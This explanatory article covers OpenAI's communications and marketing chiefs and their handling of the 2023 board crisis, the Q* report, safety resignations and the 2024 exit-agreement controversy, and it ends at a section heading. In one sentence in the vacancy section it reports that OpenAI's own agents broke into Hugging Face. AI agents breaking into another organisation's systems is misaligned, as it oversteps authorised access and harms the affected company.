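# OpenAI's communications and marketing chiefs and their handling of safety controversies

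## Who held the posts, whom they reported to and how they saw the job

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and a group of researchers founded it in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do) benefits all of humanity. A large business then grew up under the nonprofit. As late as June 2024, UC Today's *OpenAI 'Pushes Mission Forward' With New CFO and CPO* (2024) called OpenAI "technically a nonprofit" in an article about its plans to raise revenue. By March 2025 its products had hundreds of millions of users, according to OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025). Because of its mission, OpenAI's public statements about safety matter more than ordinary advertising. If the company exaggerates the care it takes, it misleads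 the people it is supposed to serve, most of whom have no other way to find out what its unreleased models do.

Two executives share most of the responsibility for how OpenAI presents itself to the public. The chief communications officer (CCO) runs press relations, internal messages and public statements, and the chief marketing officer (CMO) runs advertising and brand. OpenAI created the CCO post in August 2024 and the CMO post that December. Much of the evidence about how the people in these posts handled controversies consists of short statements to reporters, each attributed to one employee. These statements show the position OpenAI took, but they don't prove what the named employee knew, believed or decided.

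### The people

Hannah Wong came to OpenAI from Apple in 2021, when it was still a small research lab, and built its communications team. She led the team when the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Axios' *OpenAI names Hannah Wong as chief communications officer* first reported her promotion in August 2024 and listed her duties: media relations, internal communications, strategic messaging, events, brand design, social media, and community and talent partnerships. The team had eight members when ChatGPT launched in late 2022 and more than 50, in the United States, Europe and Asia, by the time she was promoted.

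Lindsey Held (Lindsey Held Bolton in later reports) was head of public relations in 2024 and vice president of communications by the end of 2025. Liz Bourgeois joined in March 2024 to lead policy communications. She had managed strategic communications at the US Treasury and at Meta, and was the first member of the team based in Washington, according to Axios' *Scoop*. OpenAI also hired for product, research and partnership communications in that round, and the team had doubled in the previous year. It is unclear whether either woman still works there as of December 2026.

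Kate Rouch joined OpenAI as its first CMO on 9 December 2024. She had previously been the first CMO of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and, before that, spent 11 years at Meta, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Names Coinbase Marketing Chief Kate Rouch as First CMO*. She stepped down in April 2026 for health reasons, Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* reported, and said she hoped to return one day in a different role. Gary Briggs, a former CMO of Meta who had stood in for her once before, became interim CMO with the job of recruiting a permanent successor.

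It is unclear whether OpenAI has fully replaced Rouch as CMO. In May 2026 Colin Fleming, until then marketing chief of the software company ServiceNow, joined OpenAI as "CMO, Business", according to Haranas (2026), *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026*. Judging by its headline, *A maturing OpenAI splits marketing duties between two CMO roles*, in the trade magazine Ad Age, treated this as a division of the job. But on 28 September, Umoh's *OpenAI is facing a communications challenge*, in Fortune, reported that the CMO role had been vacant since April. The reports would be consistent if Fleming has only the business side and Rouch's company-wide post stayed open. There is no firm evidence that OpenAI has filled that post since.

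Published accounts disagree on when Wong left. According to Axios' *OpenAI comms chief Hannah Wong to depart the company*, she announced her departure in December 2025 and left at the end of January 2026. The Information reports that she left in December. Fortune's AI reporter Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's search for a chief communications officer hits 9 months*, dates the announcement to January, but Wong's LinkedIn post refers to heading into 2026, which fits December better. eWeek's *OpenAI Communications Chief Exits* wrongly reports that she left four months after her promotion, when the gap was about 16 months. TechRadar's *OpenAI's communication chief steps down* dates the promotion to August 2024, in line with Axios, and eWeek probably mistook this for August 2025.

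### The reporting line

Wong reported to Altman both before and after her promotion. In August 2025 Fidji Simo, formerly chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart, joined as OpenAI's CEO of applications, in effect Altman's deputy. At one stage two-thirds of the organisation reported up to her, according to the Fortune editor Hinchliffe (2026), in *OpenAI hired a wave of powerful female executives*. Hinchliffe's colleague Shontell (2026), in *3 reasons OpenAI buying daily tech show TBPN for hundreds of millions*, wrote in April 2026 that Simo had been overseeing communications, but did not say since when. Simo may therefore have taken over the department later than August 2025. She and Altman jointly signed the company's farewell to Wong in December 2025, which is consistent with Wong reporting to either of them at that point.

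Wong's exit added a level to the reporting line. Held became interim lead and reported to Rouch, so the person running press relations now answered to the executive in charge of advertising. This arrangement lasted a few months at most. On 2 April 2026 OpenAI announced that it had bought TBPN, a daily online talk show about the technology business, and placed it under Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer. The next day Simo, the other executive above Held, told staff that she was going on leave, and Rouch stepped down in the same reshuffle.

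Lehane then appears as interim head of communications, though it is hard to establish when he took over from Held. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications*, wrote that he had led the team since Wong left in January. Constantin (2026), in *'Most profound shift of our lifetime'*, gave the same account, but she drew on Fortune for much of her article and so adds little independent support. Neither mentions Held. Perhaps Held led the team for only a few weeks, or perhaps Fortune left out his tenure and Lehane took over later; Rouch's exit in April would have been a natural time for the handover.

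Simo gave up her executive role in July and stayed on as an adviser. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, took over many of her responsibilities. In November, the company finally named a new head of communications and had her report to Brockman.

The reporting line matters because a communications chief depends on access more than most executives do. Umoh says that a chief's position in the hierarchy determines how much influence they have while the company is still making a decision. Bill Margaritis, who ran communications at FedEx for 15 years, told Fortune that an experienced chief communications officer sits with management, assesses risk and acts as an "early warning system for the enterprise". Someone two levels down is more likely to hear of a decision after it has been made, when only the wording is left to work on. After a safety failure, that person may end up drafting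 a reply to a reporter who already has the story, without having had the chance to argue for disclosure.

Communications chiefs at large technology companies commonly report directly to the chief executive, but far from always. Everything-PR's *Big Tech Communications* (2026), a trade site's review of 12 firms, found a stated reporting line to the chief executive at Apple, Cisco, Netflix, Intel and Adobe. At OpenAI and Microsoft, communications chiefs report through a president. Airbnb's sits on the chief executive's leadership team, and the other four companies had no stated line. The site chose its own sample and warns against treating it as a measure of the industry, but the review does suggest that OpenAI's arrangement under Brockman is not unusual. Brockman himself, however, was not a typical second-in-command in late 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026)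 quoted a source who described him as a founder "in founder mode", meeting more teams across the company than ever before. Reporting to him probably brings the communications chief closer to decisions than reporting through marketing brought Held.

### The ten-month vacancy

Wong's post was vacant for ten months between her last day and the start date OpenAI set for her successor. The company had promised a formal search, and eWeek reported that Rouch would run it, but she had left by April.

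OpenAI's first choice was Jill Hazelbaker, who had joined the ride-hailing company Uber in 2015 after senior jobs at Google and Snap. In May 2026 she became Uber's president as well as its chief corporate affairs officer. Forlini reported, citing an anonymous source familiar with the search, that OpenAI offered her the job in the spring and she turned it down. Hazelbaker declined to comment. Another source, who had spoken with OpenAI about the position, suggested likely reasons: she worked well with Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, she earned a great deal, and she lived in Washington with her family and would not move. These are guesses by people who know her, and none concerns OpenAI's conduct.

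OpenAI also spoke with Sarah O'Brien, who runs communications for the former Apple designer Jony Ive, and with Aaron Zamost, formerly of the payments company Square, according to The Information. Some candidates told the company's representatives that the job was inherently difficult because Altman and other executives had a "long leash" when they spoke in public. Altman in particular made many public appearances and seemed to set his own agenda. The Information does not say which candidates complained, and its account rests on unnamed people who had spoken to them. The worry is practical, because a communications chief has to explain the chief executive's public remarks even without any influence over them.

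Wong remembers the relationship more warmly. In August 2026 she described Altman as approachable and always willing to hear the communications team's opinion, according to The National's *'Stop with the manifestos', OpenAI's former communications director says*. Both accounts can be true, since an executive can ask for advice freely and then say what he likes. Neither account was disinterested, because Wong was speaking in public about a former employer and the candidates were considering a job.

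Meanwhile, OpenAI had not decided how senior the job should be. According to Umoh, by late September it was considering having the new chief report either to Brockman or to the CMO, a post that was also vacant. A candidate who asked about access to Altman could not have got a clear answer, and reporting to the CMO would have been a big step down for someone already president of a large public company.

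After its internal recruiters made no headway, OpenAI brought in a search firm, Daversa Partners, over the summer. In July it hired Josh King as a vice president of communications to handle financial messaging ahead of a stock market flotation. King reported to the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, and OpenAI retained the public relations firm Brunswick Group to support him. The company took another four months to name a permanent communications executive for audiences other than investors. By that point in the year, OpenAI had made a contested deal with the Pentagon and fought Musk in court, and its own agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face.

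OpenAI told Forlini in September that it wanted the right person and would not rush. That was accurate, but it omitted that a candidate had refused an offer the company made months earlier. OpenAI had also turned to a search firm after its own recruiters failed, which suggests that patience was not the only reason for the delay. Still, a poor appointment could have done more harm than a vacancy. Paul Argenti, who teaches corporate communications at Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business, told Forlini that OpenAI could certainly operate without a CCO, but he was concerned that constant controversy might lead investors to see the company as riskier and value it lower when it went public.

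On 3 November 2026 OpenAI announced that Hazelbaker was coming after all, as chief corporate affairs officer. The terms dealt with two of the known obstacles: she would stay on the East Coast and spend time in San Francisco, and she would report to Brockman. The pay on offer may also have changed, though Forlini gives no figure. According to Constantin, a company spokesperson told Bloomberg that the role was new and broader than a typical communications chief's, covering reputation, the corporate brand, social media, partnerships and public trust. The claim that it was new is only partly convincing, because Wong's duties in 2024 already included brand design, social media and partnerships. The clear changes are the title and whom the holder reports to. Hazelbaker was due to start in early December. It is unclear whether she had started by 5 December, and Lehane may still be running the team.

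### How the team described its work

Held told Axios in March 2024 that the communications team's priority was education, along with building trust and being forthright about safety work. She explained why that August, telling Axios that OpenAI's executives had become de facto spokespeople for the whole AI industry and that the team was trying to teach people how to use the tools. "It's less futuristic and scary if you understand the tangible value," she said. Wong added that the language had to be broad and simple for every audience because the technology would affect everybody. The team also used ChatGPT on its own drafts, asking it, for example, to "poke holes in this argument" or to criticise a statement from a particular audience's point of view.

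Simo took a grander view of the job in the memo that OpenAI (2026) published when it bought TBPN. She wrote that the standard communications playbook "just doesn't apply to us" because OpenAI was driving a large technological shift and its mission made it responsible for helping to create a space for constructive conversation about the changes. She wanted the technology's builders and users at the centre of that conversation, which leaves out people who are neither but may still bear the consequences. She promised TBPN editorial independence and, a paragraph later, said she looked forward to using its hosts' marketing talent elsewhere in the company. Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026) raised doubts about whether executives from competing firms would still agree to appear.

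Altman has talked about public distrust in similar terms. Umoh quotes him as saying that the industry had done a "terrible job" of explaining AI's benefits, and that if the public misunderstood OpenAI's approach to safety, "that means we've done a bad job of communicating". This is a limited admission, because it assumes that people who object to the approach have misunderstood it, rather than understood it and disagreed.

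Wider use of AI has not made Americans warmer towards it either. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users when Held spoke in August 2024 and has gained several times that number since. In a Pew survey of August 2026, which Umoh also cites, 8% of Americans were more excited than concerned about AI, down from 18% in 2021. These figures give little support to the idea that fear fades as people learn what the tools are for. However, one company's press office can't be held responsible for national opinion, and the fall might have been steeper without the effort to educate people.

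After leaving OpenAI, Wong moved partly towards a different explanation. She told an event held by the media intelligence company Clipbook in August 2026 that companies needed to do "more showing and less telling", and asked technology executives to stop publishing manifestos. Her example, according to The National, was an executive who promises that AI will create opportunities for all after laying off a couple of thousand people. She said such mixed messages open a credibility gap. She was speaking a few weeks after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had published an essay of more than 6,000 words on AI, and she was discussing the whole industry rather than singling out OpenAI. Held had attributed people's fear to unfamiliarity, but in Wong's example people distrust companies because of what they do, which better wording cannot repair. Her remedy was still close to the old one: companies should find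 good uses of AI and hold them up "like a beacon".

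## The board crisis of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, and by the following Tuesday night it had agreed to take him back. Wong, who reported to Altman, worked under two interim chief executives in between. She spoke for a company whose board and senior managers wanted different outcomes, and each side issued its own account in OpenAI's name.

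### Five days of statements

The board made the first statement, which OpenAI (2023) published on its website. The directors said they had concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered them in doing their job, but they gave no example. The four directors were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and said they expected a "seamless transition". They also said Brockman would give up the chair of the board but stay at the company, but he quit soon afterwards.

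Murati told staff that day that she was "honored and humbled" to take over and asked them to stay focused, according to a memo that Bloomberg saw and NDTV reported. On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, sent staff a memo, which Axios printed in full in *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023). He wrote that the announcement "took us all by surprise" and said "definitively" that the board had not acted over "malfeasance or anything related to our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices". He called the dismissal a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board.

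The two accounts are compatible, since a chief executive who is less than candid with his board has a communication problem with it. But the directors blamed Altman, while Lightcap blamed nobody in particular. Lightcap also sounded surer than the rest of his memo justified, since he told staff that managers were still talking to the board to understand its reasons. Perhaps a director had given him an assurance that he chose not to quote.

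The board had said nothing more since midday on Friday, according to Axios, so the managers' version went largely unanswered. Ragan's *Executive communications lessons from OpenAI’s firing of Sam Altman*, written for communications professionals, criticised the directors for poor planning because Brockman reportedly learned of the decision only minutes ahead, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, heard at almost the same time as the public. The directors may have had a better reason for the silence that followed. The blogger Reece (2025) quotes a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who writes that Murati had given the directors some of their most detailed evidence of Altman's management failings. They felt they could not reveal this. They were also counting on her to calm the staff, but she was leading a revolt against them.

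On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Shear wrote publicly that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. But he was struggling to get the board to explain its reasons, and he threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a timeline from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

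On Monday, more than 700 employees, well over 90% of the staff, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless Altman returned. Sutskever also changed sides. He said he regretted the dismissal and voted to bring Altman back, as The Decoder (2024) recounts. The letter was the employees' own statement, but it showed that the directors no longer spoke for most of the company.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI's account on the social network X announced an "agreement in principle" for Altman's return, in a post that the programmer Willison (2023) copied to his blog. The new board would have Bret Taylor as chair, along with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo. OpenAI had published the case for removing Altman on its official channel that Friday, but when it announced his return it did not say whether the original charge had been true. Altman did not address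 this either in the long message to staff that OpenAI published on 29 November. He thanked the departing directors, said he bore Sutskever "zero ill will", told staff that the company had not lost a single employee and promised more investment in safety. Taylor promised an independent review.

### The Q* report and Held's reply

On 22 November, hours after the announcement of Altman's return, Reuters published a different explanation for his dismissal. It reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a discovery that they said could threaten humanity. The letter concerned a project called Q* (pronounced Q-Star), which could solve maths problems at grade-school level. Some at OpenAI thought it might be a step towards AGI. Reuters based the article, *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023), on two unnamed sources and acknowledged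 that its reporters had not seen the letter. The sources said the letter was one of several grievances, which included worries about selling advances before anyone understood the consequences.

Reuters also had what looked like confirmation from inside the company. One source said that Murati had told employees about Q* and a letter to the board. Held addressed this in her reply to The Verge, saying that Murati "told employees what the media reports were about" but did not comment on whether they were accurate.

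Held disputed only how Reuters had characterized Murati's message to staff, and did not address the report's main claim. Reuters had reported that Q* existed, that researchers had written to the board about it, that the letter arrived before the dismissal and that it contributed to the decision. Held's statement could be correct whether these claims were true or false. The Verge nevertheless wrote that Held had refuted the report, and readers on the forum LessWrong soon pointed out that her statement had not done so.

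There are fair reasons for answering so narrowly. The letter, if it existed, had gone to a board that was fighting the company's managers, and three of its four members were about to leave. Held may have had no way to find out what the board had received. Companies also rarely discuss unreleased research. And her point had some weight, because an acknowledgement by a senior executive would have been much stronger evidence than the two anonymous sources on which the story otherwise rested.

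Reuters revised its story during the day. An early version, carried by NDTV, called the letter "a catalyst that caused the board to oust Altman" and said OpenAI had declined to comment. The later version, in The Jerusalem Post, called the letter a key development ahead of the dismissal, a much weaker claim because it no longer said the letter caused the dismissal. It also included a spokesperson's reply about Murati, noting that the reply came after publication. It is unclear whether OpenAI's reply prompted the weaker wording. Reuters kept the claim that Murati had acknowledged the letter and printed the company's objection beside it.

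The firmer denials came from unnamed sources. One person told The Verge that the directors had never received such a letter and that research progress played no part in the dismissal. *About That OpenAI 'Breakthrough'*, a post on the technology blog Pixel Envy, pointed out that The Verge had one source and Reuters had two. A week later, two people familiar with the board's thinking told the news site The Messenger that no letter had arrived and that it was unclear whether anyone had written one, according to AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023). An unnamed OpenAI spokesperson also went further than Held had, telling The Atlantic that the researchers' concerns had not prompted the board's action, but would not discuss Q* itself.

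The project was real. In July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI was developing a reasoning system under the name Strawberry, and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) described it as the current version of Q*. Nobody is known to have produced a copy of the letter. The anonymous accounts conflict, and some sources may have talked to more than one outlet, so the number of sources behind each account is weak evidence. Reuters was probably right about the research and wrong, or at least too confident, about its role in the dismissal.

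### Whether safety was the cause

Lightcap's claim that safety practices were not behind the dismissal received its strongest support four months later, in March 2024, when OpenAI published a summary of the law firm WilmerHale's findings. The firm had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people for a special committee of the new board. It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust between the old board and Altman, and found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the speed of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. WilmerHale also found that the old board had acted within its powers but too fast, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

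WilmerHale also found that the old board's announcement of 17 November had accurately described its decision and reasons. This finding received less attention, although the board's stated reason was that Altman had not been candid. The summary supports both Lightcap's account and the directors' account of their motives. It does not settle whether the directors were right about Altman and, as Fortune (2024) noted, does not explain what caused the loss of trust. The committee that oversaw the review consisted of Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back. They had an interest in finding the deal sound, but this is not evidence that they influenced the lawyers.

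Toner had begun to give her side in December 2023. She told the Wall Street Journal that the aim had been to make OpenAI stronger and better able to achieve its mission, and accused the company of an "intimidation tactic" to make her restore Altman (Fortune, 2023). She was more specific in a podcast interview in May 2024. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports her saying that the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched, and that Altman had more than once given the directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes.

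Taylor and Summers wrote that they did not accept Toner and McCauley's claims, replying in The Economist, where the two women had also published an article. They said ChatGPT had begun as a research project built on a model that had been available for months. That is a reasonable answer to the complaint about Twitter, since few people at OpenAI expected the product to become as popular as it did. They also wrote that the review had rejected the idea that any kind of AI safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman. This is broader than the published summary, in which WilmerHale mentioned only "product safety or security". A director can think the products are safe enough and still object to being misinformed about how the company checks them.

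Later accounts suggest this is close to what happened. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of an excerpt from Hagey's book, describes a board meeting in the winter of 2022. Altman told the directors that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, the model OpenAI was then preparing. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one.

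Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, mainly over its move away from its nonprofit origins, came to trial in May 2026 and produced more evidence. In a recorded deposition shown to jurors, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by the deployment safety board, an internal group that examines risky releases, when they had not. Asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she said "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Toner testified to a pattern of secrecy, dishonesty and resistance to oversight, and repeated the story about ChatGPT's launch, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). McCauley also described concerns about Altman's truthfulness, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

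On one reading, Lightcap's message is still accurate. Nobody has shown that a dangerous model or a safety failure set off the dismissal, and Shear, whom the old board had chosen, said that safety was not the reason, as did WilmerHale. The directors had other grievances. Hagey told a podcast that there had been a year-long struggle over who should sit on the board, as TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit* recounts. In autumn 2023 senior staff also complained to the directors that Altman was psychologically abusive and set employees against one another, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *Before Sam Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Leaders Were Warned of Abusive Behavior*. A board might dismiss a chief executive for such conduct even if it had no concerns about safety.

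The other reading is that the directors lost trust in Altman partly because of what he told them about safety, so it is misleading to separate the loss of trust from safety. OpenAI's nonprofit board existed to make sure that the company developed AGI for everyone's benefit, and it could not do that if it had the wrong information about safety approvals, a subject on which Altman was allegedly less than candid. Fortune (2025) took this view when it attributed the dismissal to concerns about Altman's leadership and his communication with the board, "particularly regarding AI safety".

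The second reading fits the later evidence better, with a reservation. Toner knew about the GPT-4 episode before the dismissal, but it is less clear whether the directors had heard Murati's story about the lawyers by then. Lightcap's message was probably accurate in that no unsafe product prompted the board to act. But staff and outsiders could easily have taken it to mean that the dispute had nothing to do with safety, which now looks wrong. Lightcap may not have known at the time that safety was involved.

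### Wong's part

Wong's role in the crisis is poorly documented. When she resigned two years later, eWeek called her "instrumental" in managing it, but gave no example of what she did. In his message of 29 November, Altman listed a "Hannah", almost certainly Wong, among 17 members of a leadership team that was "clearly ready to run the company without me". He thanked them as a group and did not describe her work.

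There is no firm public evidence of when she learned of the dismissal. Lightcap's phrase "took us all by surprise" suggests that she found out with everyone else, and WilmerHale found that the board gave key stakeholders no advance notice. But someone had to post the announcement on OpenAI's website, and it is unclear whether that person worked for her. It is also unclear whether her team drafted the memos that Murati and Lightcap sent. The trial did little to answer these questions. The exhibits that drew press attention were executives' messages, including texts between Altman and Murati during his removal that became a popular joke online, according to Fortune (2026).

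Wong made her clearest statement in her own name in March 2024, just before OpenAI published the summary of WilmerHale's review. The New York Times had reported that Murati wrote Altman a private memo questioning his management and took her concerns to the board. According to The Hans India, Wong replied that the senior team, led by Murati as interim chief executive, had asked for Altman's return. She said his team's strong support showed that he was "an effective CEO who is open to different points of view". She added that OpenAI looked forward to the findings of the review "versus unsubstantiated claims".

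Wong did not deny that Murati had complained about Altman, but pointed to Murati's support for him after his removal, as though that answered the complaints. In her deposition two years later, Murati said that Altman told different people different things and had undermined her in her job. She had backed his return, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*, because she believed OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart. Wong may not have known this in March 2024, but at least one of the executives whose support she cited had wanted to save the company and had serious doubts about Altman.

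## Safety departures and exit agreements in 2024

In March 2024, Held told Axios that OpenAI aimed to be "really transparent in our communications and forthright about our safety work". Between May and August, reporters, former employees and a US senator asked the company about its safety testing, its security and the contracts it gave to departing employees. OpenAI usually replied, but often answered only part of what they had asked.

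### The resignations of Sutskever and Leike

On 13 May 2024, OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that lets ChatGPT hold lifelike spoken conversations. The next day it announced that Sutskever was leaving. Hetzner (2024) reports in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* that Jan Leike followed within hours. The two had led the superalignment team, which OpenAI announced in July 2023 to work on the risk that far more advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence.

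Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AGI. Leike at first wrote only "I resigned", but later said on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it, but he did not say whether Leike was right about its priorities. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had not given the superalignment team the computing power it had promised.

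By 23 May, OpenAI had dissolved the team and spread its members across other parts of the company, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). That may have brought safety researchers closer to the products, but it also made the promise about computing power hard to keep, because OpenAI had made it to a team that no longer existed.

### How the exit agreement worked

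Few former employees would talk about the resignations, and the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper found a reason. In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, published on 17 May, Piper (2024) described an exit agreement that put a departing employee's vested equity at risk. OpenAI paid its staff largely in equity units that vested gradually. Because the company is private, employees could sell these units only when it arranged a sale, known as a tender offer. They generally assumed that vested equity was as securely theirs as salary already paid.

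The exit process began with a letter, which in 2024 told departing employees with vested units that they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep those units (OpenAI, 2024). The release lapsed if the employee did not sign it within seven days, so the real deadline was much shorter. Employees who signed received only the equity they had already earned.

By signing the exit agreement, the employee gave up almost every legal claim against OpenAI and accepted a non-disparagement clause with no end date. The clause forbade making "any disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to outsiders in a way "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". Because it listed disparaging statements separately from defamatory ones, true criticism could violate it. There were exceptions for legal orders and for rights that employees cannot sign away.

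A secrecy clause also required employees to keep the agreement's terms confidential "now and forever". They could tell a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family, but were liable if any of those people disclosed them. Former employees who declined to discuss OpenAI therefore could not explain why, and outsiders could easily mistake their silence for contentment.

Under these terms, an employee could lose vested equity by refusing to sign, or by signing and later breaking the agreement. In the second case, OpenAI could recover both the equity and its legal costs. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, did not sign. He quit because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly as AGI approached, and he confirmed publicly that he had given up what would probably have become a huge sum.

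Critics disagreed about how much else the agreement covered. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a forum post about which former employees were still bound by non-disparagement terms, read a separate ban on interfering with OpenAI's business relationships as a ban on harming its business in general. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, argued that the ban was only meant to stop people from taking those relationships with them when they left, and the post accepted that he might be right. The agreement's wording supports Hilton's reading, since it refers to relationships with particular groups such as employees, suppliers and investors.

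On 22 May, Vox published a second report by Piper, which described how OpenAI treated departing employees who hesitated to sign. When one employee asked for another week to review the documents, a representative insisted on the seven-day deadline. When another asked for two more weeks, a representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity" and said the company was "just doing things by the book". One departing employee refused to sign and sought legal advice. OpenAI then changed its approach and told him that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. He would have kept his equity but been unable to sell it while OpenAI stayed private.

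### What the company said about vested equity

OpenAI did not respond to Piper before her first article appeared. Afterwards, an unnamed spokesperson told her that the company had "never canceled any current or former employee's vested equity" and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources understood this as a change of policy. When she asked whether the policy had changed, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

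There is no known case of OpenAI cancelling vested equity. Even Kokotajlo's account is compatible with the spokesperson's statement, if he left believing he had lost his units and the company never formally cancelled them. But Piper had reported a threat, which could keep people quiet whether or not OpenAI carried it out. The spokesperson did not say whether the documents contained the threat, and the promise for the future contradicted the letter OpenAI had been sending to departing employees.

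Altman answered that question on X the next day. He wrote that the exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation", that it should never have been there, and that he was embarrassed. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He said the company was already changing the paperwork and invited worried former employees to contact him.

Piper's second report cast doubt on Altman's claim that he had not known about the equity terms. In April 2023 he had signed the incorporation documents for the holding company that handled OpenAI's equity. Under those documents, former employees would lose their vested equity if they did not sign a release within 60 days. The documents also let the company reduce to zero the equity of anyone it dismissed and decide who could take part in tender offers. Jason Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, had signed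 the exit letter with Diane Yoon, the vice president of people. Lightcap, who had written the "malfeasance" memo in November 2023, had signed the release.

Vox asked how the clauses got into the incorporation documents without Altman's knowledge. Kwon did not answer the question, but said OpenAI was sorry for the distress and was working to fix the problem. OpenAI did not respond when Vox asked whether the signatures contradicted Altman's statement.

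Gizmodo inferred from the documents that Altman did know. He may have, but his signature proves only that he approved the documents and could have read them. Chief executives often sign long contracts prepared by their lawyers. In June 2025, The OpenAI Files, a report by the watchdog groups The Midas Project and The Tech Oversight Project, made the same charge. According to *NDAs, Leaks, Lies & More* (Creators AI and Aqel, 2025), the report says that Altman approved the agreements and later told the public he had no idea of them. His denial is doubtful but not disproved, because there is no firm public evidence that he discussed the clause before May 2024.

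Kwon's position is harder to defend. He told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had caught it about a month earlier, and he took the blame for the delay. But a letter he had signed stated the condition in one plain sentence. If his team found it in April, OpenAI also had several weeks to tell former employees that their equity was safe, yet it wrote to them only after Vox's reports.

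OpenAI gave an even narrower answer about tender offers. Vox asked whether the company had used or planned to use them to cut people off from their equity. A spokesperson said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". This would reassure former employees who had joined a competitor, but not those who had refused to sign an exit agreement.

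### What the company changed

Soon after the documents became public, Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions at a staff meeting on 22 May. The next day the company confirmed that it had removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit paperwork, and it wrote to former employees. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quotes the message, in which OpenAI stated that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not the person had signed.

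OpenAI also released former employees from the nondisparagement clause "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", an exception for people to whom the company had made the same promise. Bloomberg described those released as a majority. OpenAI did not say how many people had mutual terms. Its public statement did not mention the secrecy term, so someone it had released might have wondered whether they were allowed to say so.

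Piper called these steps a huge improvement on Altman's first apology, though she noted that OpenAI had not yet promised to keep tender offers open to people who had refused to sign. The company wrote to former staff six days after her first article, which is fast for a change to so many contracts. The release also seems to have had a practical effect. Former employees later publicly opposed OpenAI's restructuring, which the old clause could have made very expensive for them.

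### The right to warn

On 4 June, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They asked AI companies not to enforce any agreement that banned criticism over risks, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) found the accompanying allegations thin. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint in the New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at the time. But Platformer acknowledged that the signatories' confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail.

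OpenAI replied that it was "proud of our track record providing the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that debate was crucial. Android Authority (2024) printed a fuller version of the reply, which also mentioned an anonymous hotline and a Safety and Security Committee. Platformer, quoting the Times, attributes the reply only to "an OpenAI spokeswoman", whose identity is unclear.

OpenAI had introduced the hotline in April, before the letter. It was a way to raise concerns with the company, but the signatories had also asked for a way to raise them with people outside it. The reply did not address that request.

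### The 2023 breach and Aschenbrenner's dismissal

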